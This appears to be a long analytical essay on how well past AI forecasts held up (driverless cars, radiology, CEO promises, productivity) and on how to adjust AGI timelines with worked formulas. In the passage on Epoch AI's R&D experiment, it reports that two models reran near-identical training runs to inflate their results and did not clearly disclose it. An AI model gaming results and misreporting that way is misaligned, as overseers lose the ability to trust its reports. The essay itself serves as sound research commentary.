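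### Experts, non-experts and a spreadsheet error

Many people discount expert forecasts of AGI because of *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012), which analysed 95 dated predictions and reported that experts did no better than anyone else. Both groups favoured dates 16 to 25 years away, a range that included 21 of 62 expert predictions (34%) and 13 of 33 non-expert predictions (39%). Both groups' predictions also resembled the 15 that had already failed.

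Armstrong and Sotala's (2012) comparison between experts and non-experts was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that their spreadsheet had no column for expertise. They had instead used a column that recorded how each person arrived at a prediction, and one of its categories was "expert authority", which roughly meant unexplained expert judgement. I. J. Good and the futurist Ray Kurzweil therefore appeared in both groups. Sotala (2016) confirmed the error in a post with the same title and pointed out that Grace could find it because the data were public.

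Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by who had made them:

| Group | 10–25 years away | More than 75 years away |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

People who worked specifically on AGI chose the 10-to-25-year range twice as often as other AI researchers did, though the numbers in each group are small.

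The resemblance between the full set of predictions and the failed ones is also misleading. By 2012, a prediction made in 2000 could have failed only if it forecast AI within 12 years, so the failures include few long forecasts. AI Impacts points out that if the full set still looks like the failures, recent forecasters must have predicted somewhat shorter waits than earlier ones did. However, a direct comparison found that predictions from before and after 2000 were similar, which is some evidence that people weren't learning much. But this research gives no good reason to treat experts and non-experts as equally unreliable.

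### Driverless cars

Companies have given much more precise dates for driverless cars than researchers gave for human-level AI.

| Forecaster | Made | Promise | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google | September 2012 | The public can ride within five years | October 2020 without a driver, a ratio of 1.6 |
| Ford | August 2016 | Large-scale driverless ride service in 2021 | Missed; its self-driving venture closed in 2022 |
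| Elon Musk, Tesla | April 2019 | A million robotaxis in 2020 | Missed; none by the deadline |
| Tekedra Mawakana, Waymo | 2025 | A million trips a week by the end of 2026 | Half a million in March 2026 |

Google met Brin's promise on time if rides with a safety driver count, because its driverless-car company, Waymo, began offering them to members of the public in 2017. Researchers surveyed in the 2016 ESPAI, who had less at stake than Brin, expected AI to be able to drive a truck better than people by about 2027, so that milestone isn't due yet.

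Waymo is now the clear leader among robotaxi companies in the United States. It operated in 15 American cities in late October 2026 (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*). That month it had about 4,000 cars and reportedly planned to have 8,000 by the end of the year (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). The country has more than 280 million registered vehicles.

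Technology Magazine's *Waymo Targets One Million Weekly Autonomous Trips by 2026* quotes Mawakana's promise. On the current trend, Waymo will probably miss it. Weekly rides doubled from 250,000 to 500,000 in the 11 months to March 2026 (InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*), and the same growth rate would give about 880,000 by the end of December. Growth has since slowed in Waymo's largest market. Hubbard's (2026) *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* reports about 357,000 rides a week in California in September, only 8% above the spring peak. If California stays at that level, Waymo would need some 640,000 rides a week from other states to reach one million, almost four times as many as they provided in the spring.

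Waymo, then operating in six metropolitan areas, also said in February that new funding would help it enter more than 20 additional cities in 2026. By late October it had added about nine. Even if it misses both targets, the ratios may not be much above 1. Driverless rides are growing fast, about a decade later than the most optimistic people expected.

### Radiology

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said hospitals should stop training radiologists. He said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he added that it might take ten.

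*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026), an anonymous website that grades well-known predictions, marks this one as missed. The number of radiologists in the United States rose 17%, from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023. A 2025 article in a Nature journal still described a significant shortage, and a projection published that year has the supply of radiologists growing another 26% by 2055 without ending the shortage.

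These figures show that Hinton's advice was bad. A doctor who began training in 2016 would have qualified around 2021 or 2022, when hospitals needed more radiologists. But the figures don't test his forecast, which was that AI would read scans better than radiologists, not that hospitals would need fewer of them. AI could have overtaken radiologists at reading most scans without reducing their numbers, because they also advise other doctors and carry out procedures. By 2025 the American regulator had authorised hundreds of AI products for radiology, so the technology had reached the profession. A fair list would record the loss of radiologists' jobs as a failed prediction and give AI's superiority at reading scans a separate entry, judged by a proper comparison between AI and radiologists.

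### Promises by the heads of AI companies

The website AI Forecast Ledger lists 11 predictions, five of which had come due by September 2026. It counts one as correct and four as missed. Three of the misses came from heads of AI companies and had deadlines in 2025. The site selects the most attention-grabbing predictions, so its success rate of one in five is weak evidence about forecasts in general.

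The clearest failure was Elon Musk's 2024 prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. AI has since solved mathematical problems that no one had been able to solve, but in the ordinary sense of the prediction, it still isn't smarter than every person at everything. The arrival ratio is already at least 1.5.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. This prediction is better described as late at the leading AI companies, where AI now writes most of the code. If they have only just reached 90%, the ratio is about 3.5. Reaching 90% among all programmers may take much longer.

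Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in January 2025 that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and noticeably change what companies produced. Agents have since taken on a lot of software work, so this prediction too seems to have been met late. But Altman said only that this "may" happen, so his prediction could hardly be wrong.

The one success was a gold medal for AI at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The ledger credits the prediction to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who doesn't run an AI company. In his bet with the researcher Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky had put the chance at a little over 16%, against Christiano's 8%. His estimate was closer, but he hadn't predicted that AI would win gold. Eric Schmidt's forecast about mathematics is a better example of a business leader being right.

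### Productivity and jobs

The most ambitious economic forecasts date from the field's early years. In 1959 Good expected that people would no longer need to work once machines could design better machines. Recent forecasts are more modest but still differ widely. In 2023 economists at Goldman Sachs estimated that AI could add about 1.5 percentage points a year to American labour productivity growth for a decade, once companies had widely adopted it. In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu calculated that AI would raise total productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years.

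So far, productivity growth has been closer to Acemoglu's estimate. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, output per hour in the third quarter of 2026 was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, a growth rate at the low end of the range for the previous two years. Before the pandemic, output per hour typically grew by about 1.5% a year, so Goldman Sachs's estimate implies growth of around 3%. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman calls the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". He estimates that building data centres has raised American GDP by about 0.3%, but that reflects spending on AI rather than gains from using it.

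None of this proves the larger forecast wrong, because its ten years begin only when AI is in wide use. The most alarming employment forecast came from Amodei, who warned in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. The first year has passed without an effect on that scale, but the forecast runs until 2030.

Forecasters with less at stake, who mostly expected little change by now, have predicted the economy fairly well. In 2023, Open Philanthropy examined a Metaculus tournament and found that forecasters had overestimated economic indicators, but by so little that it could easily have been chance.

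### Why AI was late

The most obvious feature these late predictions share is physical action. It accounts for much of the delay in folding laundry, and a robotaxi company has to buy, charge and clean thousands of cars. But computers could steer and brake competently long before 2020, so controlling the car is not the difficult part.

Reliability was a bigger obstacle. A car can't take back a wrong turn into traffic the way a program can discard a faulty proof. Hubbard reports that remote staff helped Waymo's cars in California about once every 200 miles in the third quarter of 2026. A demonstration of a few miles would usually not include any of these interventions.

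Showing that a car is safe enough also takes a very long time. American drivers have roughly one death for every 80 million miles. At that rate, the 33 million miles Waymo drove in California that quarter would involve about 0.4 deaths, so even a record of no deaths would prove little about fatal crashes. Collisions are common enough to measure. Waymo's collision rate, which counts any contact however minor, fell to 6 per million miles, the lowest in seven quarters.

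Regulators and customers add further delay, and high costs can slow the spread of a service even when it works well. California did not approve Waymo's expansion into Sacramento and San Diego until August 2026. Before then, Waymo had stopped using freeways for more than two months, and nearly half of the miles its cars drove that quarter carried no passenger. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost about $5.50 for every dollar of revenue, according to Hong, though the division also contains other businesses.

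Finally, Ford, Tesla, Waymo and the AI companies all benefit when investors expect rapid progress, and most of the dates they promised were too early. This can't be the whole explanation, because Simon and Good had no product to promote and their errors were among the largest. They didn't know how much work remained. Forecasters made the same mistake about chess, even though it involves no physical skill, regulators or expensive accidents.

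### Are tests early and deployment late?

In the cases so far, AI has mostly passed tests earlier than forecast and come into use later than forecast, with several exceptions.

| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | Go by most expert forecasts, MATH, famous open problems, virology questions | Chess by Simon's forecast, Angry Birds |
| Use | AI companies' revenue, AI's share of work tasks | Driverless cars, replacing radiologists, AI-written code |

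Chess and Angry Birds show that AI can meet a milestone later than predicted. Angry Birds is harder to dismiss because it is more recent. The cases where AI beat forecasts, such as AI companies' revenue, matter more for the economy.

Who made the forecasts may explain part of the pattern. Companies and enthusiasts made most of the famous predictions about use that AI met late, whereas researchers and paid forecasters made most of the forecasts about tests. If companies exaggerate, their products will look late even if use is no harder to predict than test scores.

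The fairest comparison uses the same forecasters for benchmarks and real-world use. In the Metaculus tournament, Open Philanthropy found that forecasters were significantly less optimistic about benchmarks than about computing power and research papers. The evidence of a difference between benchmarks and economic indicators was weaker. LEAP's panel, by contrast, underestimated AI's revenue as well as its benchmark scores. So disinterested forecasters probably err in different directions on benchmarks and real-world use, but the gap is smaller than the famous cases suggest.

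Adoption requirements may better explain why some uses of AI spread more slowly than forecast and others faster. A company can start paying for a coding assistant in an afternoon, and a programmer can discard its bad suggestions. A new robotaxi service needs vehicles, permits and a very low rate of serious mistakes before it can carry passengers. Forecasts that didn't account for those requirements were years too early, while revenue from software, which has few such requirements, grew faster than most forecasters expected.

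## Whether the record on milestones carries over to AGI

AI has mostly passed tests earlier than forecast, while uses that depend on permits, vehicles or very low error rates have arrived later than expected. AGI could follow either pattern. People who would shorten AGI forecasts argue that the causes of the early milestones will also produce AGI. Sceptics reply that those causes will not produce the last and hardest parts of AGI.

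### The case for shared causes

AlphaGo could only play Go and AlphaFold 2 could only predict protein structures, so forecasters could learn little about one field from an early arrival in the other. But the same few language models reached most of the milestones since 2022, passing tests in mathematics, programming and virology. Developers improved these models mainly with more computing power and better general training, without programming in knowledge of each subject.

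Those causes are still at work. Sarma and colleagues estimate that the computing power used to train leading models has grown by a factor of four to six each year since 2010. In March 2025 Todd named four drivers of progress: initial training on large amounts of data, reinforcement learning, giving models more computing time for each answer, and software that lets them work as agents. He predicted that all four would continue to produce progress through 2028, and so far they have. If the same drivers lead to AGI, people who underestimated their effect on benchmarks have probably underestimated their effect on AGI too.

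Most of the large forecasting errors since 2022 were in the same direction, which bad luck alone would not produce. But they amount to only a few independent surprises, and the error on the laboratory trial with novices was in the opposite direction.

Another argument is that the forecasters who underestimated progress on milestones are the same ones who expect AGI late. In the XPT, superforecasters gave lower probabilities than experts did to both an Olympiad gold medal by 2025 and AGI by 2030. This argument was stronger in 2025 than it is now, because superforecasters have since moved to a slightly earlier AGI date than the experts. It still partly applies to the LEAP panel as a whole, which greatly underestimated FrontierMath scores and puts AGI around mid-century. In the AI Digest survey, however, people who expected HLMI late forecast benchmark results at least as well as those who expected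 it soon.

The shared-cause argument fails if AGI needs a different method. Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for work on neural networks, argues that language models can't reach human-level intelligence because they lack a model of the world, grounding in the senses and the ability to plan. Sarma and colleagues quote him as saying in 2024 that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", and possibly much longer. Gary Marcus is more doubtful and questions how far deep learning can go.

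Even if LeCun is right about language models, the early milestones could still be informative. The trend in Go continued through several changes of method, so a forecaster didn't need to know which method would succeed. In protein structure prediction, however, progress on the hardest targets stopped for about a decade until researchers learned to use evolutionary data. A missing idea can therefore delay a field for years, and nobody can tell in advance whether one is delaying AGI.

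### Tasks that are easy to measure

People who write lists of milestones tend to choose tasks with clear results, because a milestone needs a test. Clear results also make those tasks easier for developers to train on. Sarma and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it, and note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. AI could therefore beat forecasts on nearly every list while making ordinary progress at work that nobody can score.

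There is some direct evidence of such a gap. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers were 19% slower with AI tools than without them, although they believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Epoch AI later gave six models 11 tasks drawn from its own work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. In October 2026, a month after AI had reached 94% on FrontierMath, they summarised the verdict on whether AI could take over that work as "not yet".

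One reply is that the record includes revenue as well as test scores. AI companies' revenue also grew faster than forecast, and customers pay for help with plenty of work that has no answer key. Another reply is that models may learn to judge work that a computer can't check. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), a researcher at a leading AI company said the threshold to watch is whether a model can evaluate and rank its own answers. He expected human time to stop limiting progress once a model could do this.

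The objection is a good reason to give benchmarks less weight, but it doesn't show that current AGI forecasts are right. The objection may also become harder to test. In a November post, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's evaluators find that abilities relevant to AI research are improving quickly and getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

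### The slowest task

HLMI covers every task, so it arrives only when AI can do the last one. Suppose there are 30 tasks, and each has a 90% chance of being something AI can do by some year. If the tasks are independent, the chance that AI can do all 30 by then is 0.9^30, or about 4%. For that chance to reach 50%, the chance for each task would have to be about 97.7%.

The effect on dates is just as large. If each of the 30 tasks has the lognormal forecast used earlier, with a median of 10 years and a spread of 1, the median wait for all of them is about 74 years. Researchers' 2016 forecasts, which put most milestones within a decade and HLMI much later, can therefore be consistent with each other. If AI took half the expected time on 25 of the tasks but the full time on the other five, the median wait for all 30 would fall by only 39%, to about 45 years.

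The usual reply is that the tasks are not independent, because a better general model makes many of them feasible at the same time. ChatGPT met five of the survey's milestones at once. The table shows the effect of this dependence, assuming that arrival times are jointly lognormal.

| Correlation between any two arrival times | Chance that all 30 tasks have arrived |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4% |
| 0.2 | 19% |
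| 0.5 | 42% |
| 0.8 | 66% |
| 1 | 90% |

So the 4% is far too low for tasks that depend on the same models. But assuming a single correlation across all tasks is also too simple. By mid-2023, AI was ahead of forecasts at writing text and code but behind them at folding laundry. This suggests that progress on physical tasks, which are also the most likely to come last, is only loosely correlated with progress on other tasks.

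Dropping the requirement that AGI do every task changes the probability more than any plausible correlation between tasks would. If the tasks are independent, the chance that at least 27 of the 30 have arrived is about 65%, compared with 4% for all 30. A definition of AGI that requires only "most economically valuable work", like Sarma and colleagues', largely avoids the problem.

The other reply is that AI may speed up research on the remaining tasks. If building a sufficiently dexterous robot would take 20 years at the old pace of research, doubling the pace would cut that to 10. The strength of this reply depends on how well AI can do research, and the best evidence concerns its ability to do AI research.

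### AI doing AI research

OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days (*Research acceleration*, 2026). It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. By mid-August, its agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day its human research staff worked.

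The company's later figures, reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), show that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

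OpenAI is measuring its own product, and its researchers choose which tasks to give the agents, so these rates don't describe AI research as a whole. High-level planning is still a minimal part of what the agents write. OpenAI also expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and become the bottleneck. If AI did 80% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go at most five times as fast.

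Outside evidence comes from METR, which studied Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October 2026. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration. On those figures, AI alone had raised the pace to about 1.8 times the earlier pace. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power as the explanation, and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

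The estimate is very uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research by mid-July.

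Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes METR's assessment as a reason to expect powerful AI sooner. He writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own successors without human help, less than a year away. He is right to call it naive, because a speed-up that may be anywhere from slight to nearly threefold is too uncertain to support so precise a date. According to The Decoder, Anthropic said in June that AI had not achieved full self-improvement, though it "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for".

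The least favourable result comes from Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). Two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had to invent a new way of training a language model. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on graphics chips and no internet access. The researchers compared the results with a method recently invented by humans, which neither model had seen, in which a model learns from its own mistakes.

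Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, or 35% if we generously ignore how much its method slowed training. Fable achieved nothing useful. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs to make their methods look better by chance, and neither clearly disclosed this. Newer models that had probably read the original paper still fell short, so having the right idea was not the only difficulty. Owen and Bye conclude that AI is "far from automating AI R&D", but also that progress has been exceptionally fast.

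This was a single hard task. The human method was a published success, and many human researchers given the same budget would presumably have failed to match it. But the experiment does test whether an agent can complete a whole project without help, which OpenAI's success rates don't measure. If an agent had a 46% chance of completing each task unaided, it would complete a ten-task project about once in 2,400 attempts. People at OpenAI prevent such failures by stepping in. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the six months before September needed at least one intervention.

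Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Fifteen distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected having ideas to be harder. Two thought that producing ideas was easy and that the problem was telling good ones from bad. In mathematics, a proof checker solves that problem, which may be why Claude could contribute a central idea to the Riemann proof while Fable could not improve a training method.

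The interviews also show why people read the same evidence differently. Most interviewees at leading AI companies saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. One former company researcher said that colleagues remembered the objections of two and four years earlier, which "just turned out to be false". This fairly describes much of the record since 2022. But people remember failed objections more easily than promises that weren't met, and those who believe in fast progress are more likely to join these companies.

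### Short-run accuracy and long-run beliefs

It would be good evidence for an early date if the people who forecast best in the short run also expected AGI soon. In the closest available test, the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute compared forecasters' short-run accuracy with their views on long-term risks of catastrophe by 2100. It found almost no correlation for any of the risks, and none of the correlations was statistically significant.

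Sceptics can fairly cite this against anyone who treats success on benchmark questions as evidence of skill at predicting the distant future. But views on risk are different from views on when AGI will arrive, since someone can expect AGI in 2030 and think it safe. Superforecasters and AI experts disagreed substantially about the risk from AI even though their median probabilities of AGI by 2100 were fairly similar, so their disagreement must have come mostly from something other than timing. The accuracy score is also a poor measure of insight into AI, because many of the questions were about other subjects, such as hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons.

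A more direct test will come in 2030, when the question of whether Nick Bostrom will affirm that AGI exists resolves. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters gave it 1%. If he does affirm it, the result will favour the experts by nine to one, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters only slightly, because they gave that outcome 99% and the experts gave it 91%.

### Evidence that forecasters have already used

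Even if the milestones are relevant, a forecaster may have already taken them into account. According to Sarma and colleagues, Metaculus users put AGI in about 2070 when asked in 2020 and in about 2033 by early 2026, although their definition of AGI is easier to meet than most. Someone who now forecasts 2033 has presumably counted the early milestones already.

Forecasters who have updated may still not have updated enough, though. The XPT's superforecasters raised their MATH forecasts after Minerva's result, but by far too little. The current forecasts also predate some of the evidence. LEAP's panellists gave their AGI dates in April and May 2026, before the Navier–Stokes proof and METR's study of Anthropic. They had already allowed some chance of such results, so the results should change their dates only to the extent that they were unexpected.

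### How the definition decides which cases are closer

The arguments for and against transfer are stronger for some targets than for others. The table compares four targets with the past cases they most resemble.

| Target | What it requires | Closest past cases |
|---|---|---|
| Automated AI researcher | Mostly software work, partly checkable | Early: benchmarks, mathematics |
| AGI as LEAP defines it | 90% of non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation, at expert level | Mixed |
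| HLMI | Every task, including physical ones | Late: laundry, driving |
| FAOL | Every occupation | Late: driving, radiology |

Automated AI research resembles the milestones that arrived early because developers can run many attempts and measure a good part of the result, and because their best-funded teams are working on it. Epoch AI's experiment shows that the resemblance is imperfect. HLMI is closer to the milestones that arrived late. A company can't release a robot surgeon that works only 95% of the time, and progress on mathematics doesn't show how long the remaining 5% will take. However, HLMI counts what machines could do, whereas some of the delay in driverless cars came from regulators and costs.

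Dario Amodei expects the first target to lead quickly to the rest. He argues that AI that is good at coding and research helps build the next generation of models. In January 2026 he predicted that models would reach the level of Nobel laureates in several fields within one to two years. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who call AI a "normal technology", expect factors such as regulation, organisational change and physical infrastructure to slow its effect on the economy even if it becomes very capable. Amodei could be right about how capable models will become while Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the economy.

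Other sceptics do dispute the capabilities. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* predicts that AGI will be neither present nor imminent on that date, partly because models failed puzzles that are easy for people and made mistakes such as treating an event in 2025 as the cause of one in 2024. Those were the models of 2025, and the results of *Humanity's First Exam* suggest that such errors are now much rarer. The prediction could still be correct for HLMI, which also requires machines to master physical tasks, on which the early milestones provide the least evidence.

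Automated AI research might eventually speed up the automation of those tasks too. Better models can design robots and test them in simulation, but a developer still has to build the robots and find out how often they fail. Milestones that arrived earlier than forecast are therefore a good reason to expect automated AI research sooner, but a weaker reason to expect HLMI sooner by the same proportion.

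## How to calculate the change in an AGI forecast

Forecasters who accept that early milestones are a reason to expect AGI sooner still have to decide how many years to take off their forecast. Two simple calculations can help. The first corrects the date by the size of past errors, and the second gives more weight to the forecasters who made smaller errors. Inputs without a named source are illustrative and meant to be replaced with the reader's own.

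### Correcting the date

Suppose that forecasts about AI share a general bias, a factor by which milestones tend to arrive earlier or later than predicted. A forecaster can estimate that factor from past cases and apply some of it to AGI:

new wait = old wait × exp(w × B × x), where B = τ² ÷ (τ² + σ² ÷ n)

- **Old wait** is the number of years from the day of the AGI forecast to its median date.
- **x** is the average of the natural logarithms of the arrival ratios. It is negative if milestones tended to come early.
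- **n** is the number of effectively independent cases.
- **σ**, the case spread, is how much single cases vary around the general bias.
- **τ**, the prior spread, is how large the forecaster thought the general bias might be before looking at any cases.
- **B** is the share of the observed average that the forecaster should believe. It is close to 0 for a few scattered cases and close to 1 for many consistent ones.
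- **w**, the relevance weight, runs from 0 (milestones say nothing about AGI) to 1 (AGI forecasts have the same bias in full).

A commenter on *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines* justifies using logarithms by assuming that a forecaster is as likely to overestimate the wait by a factor of two as to underestimate it by a factor of two. If so, one should average the logarithms of the waits, but not the logarithms of the probabilities.

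Take an average ratio of 0.6, a prior spread of 0.5 and a case spread of 0.8. The prior spread means that, before seeing the cases, the forecaster thought it about two-thirds likely that the general factor lay between 0.61 and 1.65. With four independent cases, the calculation is:

1. x = ln(0.6) = −0.51.
2. B = 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0.64 ÷ 4) = 0.61.
3. B × x = −0.31, and exp(−0.31) = 0.73.
4. A 40-year wait becomes 40 × 0.73, or about 29 years.

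The table gives the new wait for other numbers of cases and for a relevance weight of one half.

| Effectively independent cases | New wait, full relevance | New wait, half relevance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 years | 37 years |
| 4 | 29 years | 34 years |
| 32 | 25 years | 32 years |

A list of 32 milestones usually belongs near the middle row, because the outcomes are correlated.

The prior spread matters about as much as the number of cases. Someone who thought beforehand that forecasters were unlikely to share a large bias might use a spread of 0.3, which would shorten a 40-year forecast to 33 years. Someone with no firm opinion might use 1, which would shorten it to 26.

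The relevance weight can't be calculated from a formula, but it should be higher for automated AI research than for HLMI. With a weight of 0.3 and four cases, the 40-year wait falls only to about 36 years.

### Adding late and pending cases

The average ratio affects the result more than any other input, and it is also the easiest to distort. Suppose the four cases have ratios of 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 1.44. Their geometric mean is 0.6, as in the example. An advocate who left out the late case would get 0.45.

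The forecaster can then add a milestone forecast to take five years that is still pending after ten. Its ratio is at least 2, but entering exactly 2 assumes that it will arrive today. A better estimate is the average logarithm of the ratio among milestones that take at least twice as long as forecast. The forecaster starts with a guess at the general bias, uses it to estimate the pending case, recalculates the bias and repeats until the numbers stop changing. In this example, the pending case ends up with a ratio of about 3.

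| Cases in the calculation | Average ratio | New wait |
|---|---|---|
| The three early ones | 0.45 | 26 years |
| All four that arrived | 0.60 | 29 years |
| With the pending one entered as 2 | 0.76 | 33 years |
| With the pending one entered as 3 | 0.83 | 35 years |

One late case and one pending case remove almost two-thirds of the correction, from 14 years to five.

The method also assumes that a forecaster who was wrong about milestones was wrong about AGI in the same proportion. In the surveys of AI researchers, the forecast date for HLMI moved largely independently of the milestone dates, which is a reason to doubt this assumption. A low relevance weight is only a rough way to account for that doubt.

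### Reweighting the forecasters

The second method does not change anyone's AGI forecast, but changes how much to trust each group. It suits the XPT, where superforecasters and experts answered the same questions about AI. Experts gave the actual outcome 2.3 times the probability that superforecasters did on MATH, 3.5 times on MMLU, 2.2 times on QuALITY and 3.7 times on the Olympiad.

The calculation uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence:

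new odds = old odds × Gᵐ

The odds are the weight on the experts divided by the weight on the superforecasters. G, the typical ratio between the two groups' probabilities, is the fourth root of the product of the four ratios, or 2.8. The exponent m is the number of independent questions that would provide as much evidence as these four. If W is the experts' new share of the weight, the pooled forecast is W times the experts' probability plus (1 − W) times the superforecasters' probability.

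If the superforecasters and the experts start with equal weights, the pooled chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm AGI by 2030 is 5%, the average of their 1% and 9% forecasts. The table also includes a pooled forecast for 2050, for which the superforecasters gave 20.5% and the experts gave 46%.

| The four questions are worth | Multiplier | Weight on experts | AGI by 2030 | AGI by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
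| Nothing | 1 | 50% | 5% | 33% |
| One question | 2.8 | 74% | 7% | 39% |
| Two questions | 8 | 89% | 8% | 43% |
| Four questions | 65 | 98% | 9% | 46% |

The second row is the most reasonable because better language models contributed to all four outcomes. A forecaster who doubts that skill on benchmarks carries over to AGI can reduce m further. With m at one half, the multiplier is 1.7 and the chance of AGI by 2030 is 6%.

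The result depends on the starting weights as well as the evidence. Someone who began with 80% on the superforecasters, because of their record in other fields, would move from 2.6% to 4.3%. The result also depends on which questions are used to score the groups. Across all 38 resolved questions, the Forecasting Research Institute found a statistically insignificant gap of only 0.18 standard deviations between the most and least accurate groups, so scoring them on all the questions would hardly change the weights. Using only the AI questions is defensible on the grounds that AI forecasting is a separate skill, but not because those questions produce a larger change in the forecast.

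Epoch AI has combined published forecasts in a similar way, but with weights based on its team members' judgement. They estimated how likely each forecaster was to be well calibrated, and Epoch AI scaled these estimates to add up to one and used them to calculate a weighted average of the forecasts. It warns against reading the results as exact probabilities, partly because the forecasts define AGI differently. The same caution applies to weights based on a track record, which look more objective than they are when the record consists of four related questions.

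Reweighting also can't produce an answer outside the range of the original forecasts. Superforecasters' and experts' answers to the four AI questions suggest that both groups underestimated the pace of AI progress, but no choice of weights will raise the chance of AGI by 2030 above 9%.

Other good forecasters gave much higher figures. Hadshar reports that the forecasting group Samotsvety put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 31% in January 2023, though the group used a different definition and had seen ChatGPT, which came out after the XPT closed. Giving Samotsvety one-third of the weight would raise the equally weighted average from 5% to about 14%. The choice of forecasters can therefore change the average more than reweighting the existing ones by their scores.

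### Shared causes and the width of the forecast

Either method most often gives a dramatic result when a forecaster counts one cause many times. To avoid this, the forecaster can treat outcomes as one case if they would probably all have been different without a particular model or technique.

A less obvious mistake is to move the median without changing the spread. Errors in both directions are evidence that forecasters were overconfident, and perhaps also that their forecasts were too late. In *You should forecast the future of AI*, Carlini (2024) writes that many people he talks to hold very confident opinions on AI, and he thinks they would have been just as confident five years earlier, and completely wrong. Some thought AI couldn't do things it has since done, while others expected easy successes that still haven't come.

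That impression comes from conversations, but Carlini, a computer scientist, also designed a survey that can measure overconfidence. It has about 30 questions on the future of AI. Respondents give the probability of an event for half of the questions, and a range they are 90% sure will contain the answer for the other half. He planned to send people their results every January from 2026 to 2030.

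A forecaster can use such ranges to correct the spread. Suppose someone's 90% ranges contained only 60% of the answers. On a bell curve, the middle 90% extends 1.64 standard deviations to each side of the median and the middle 60% extends 0.84, so the ranges should have been about twice as wide (1.64 ÷ 0.84 = 1.95). The table applies this correction to a lognormal AGI forecast with an initial spread of 0.5.

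| Median wait | Spread | Chance of AGI within 10 years | Chance of waiting over 60 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 years | 0.5 | 0.3% | 21% |
| 29.3 years | 0.5 | 1.6% | 8% |
| 29.3 years | 1.0 | 14% | 24% |

Moving the median more than ten years earlier raises the chance of AGI within a decade by about one percentage point. Doubling the spread then raises it by more than twelve points. For anyone planning for the next ten years, overconfidence may be a more serious error than a late median. Correcting for overconfidence also makes late dates more likely. The wider forecast gives a 24% chance that AGI takes over 60 years, slightly more than the original forecast gave.

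### What forecasters have already changed

Both methods work best on forecasts that don't yet reflect the milestones, such as those from 2022. Many people have since revised their dates, some several times.

The table compares forecasts from October 2022, as Hadshar reports them, with the most recent ones. The 2026 figures for superforecasters and experts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's survey for LEAP. The last column shows the new wait divided by the old one, both counted from October 2022, so you can compare it with the 0.73 from the first example.

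| Group and question | Date given in 2022 | Date given in 2026 | New wait ÷ old wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, "advanced AI" then AGI | 2060 | 2047 | 0.65 |
| Experts, "advanced AI" then AGI | 2046 | 2050 | 1.17 |
| Metaculus users, general AI | 2040 | April 2030 | 0.43 |
| Metaculus users, weakly general AI | 2028 | September 2027 | about 0.9 |

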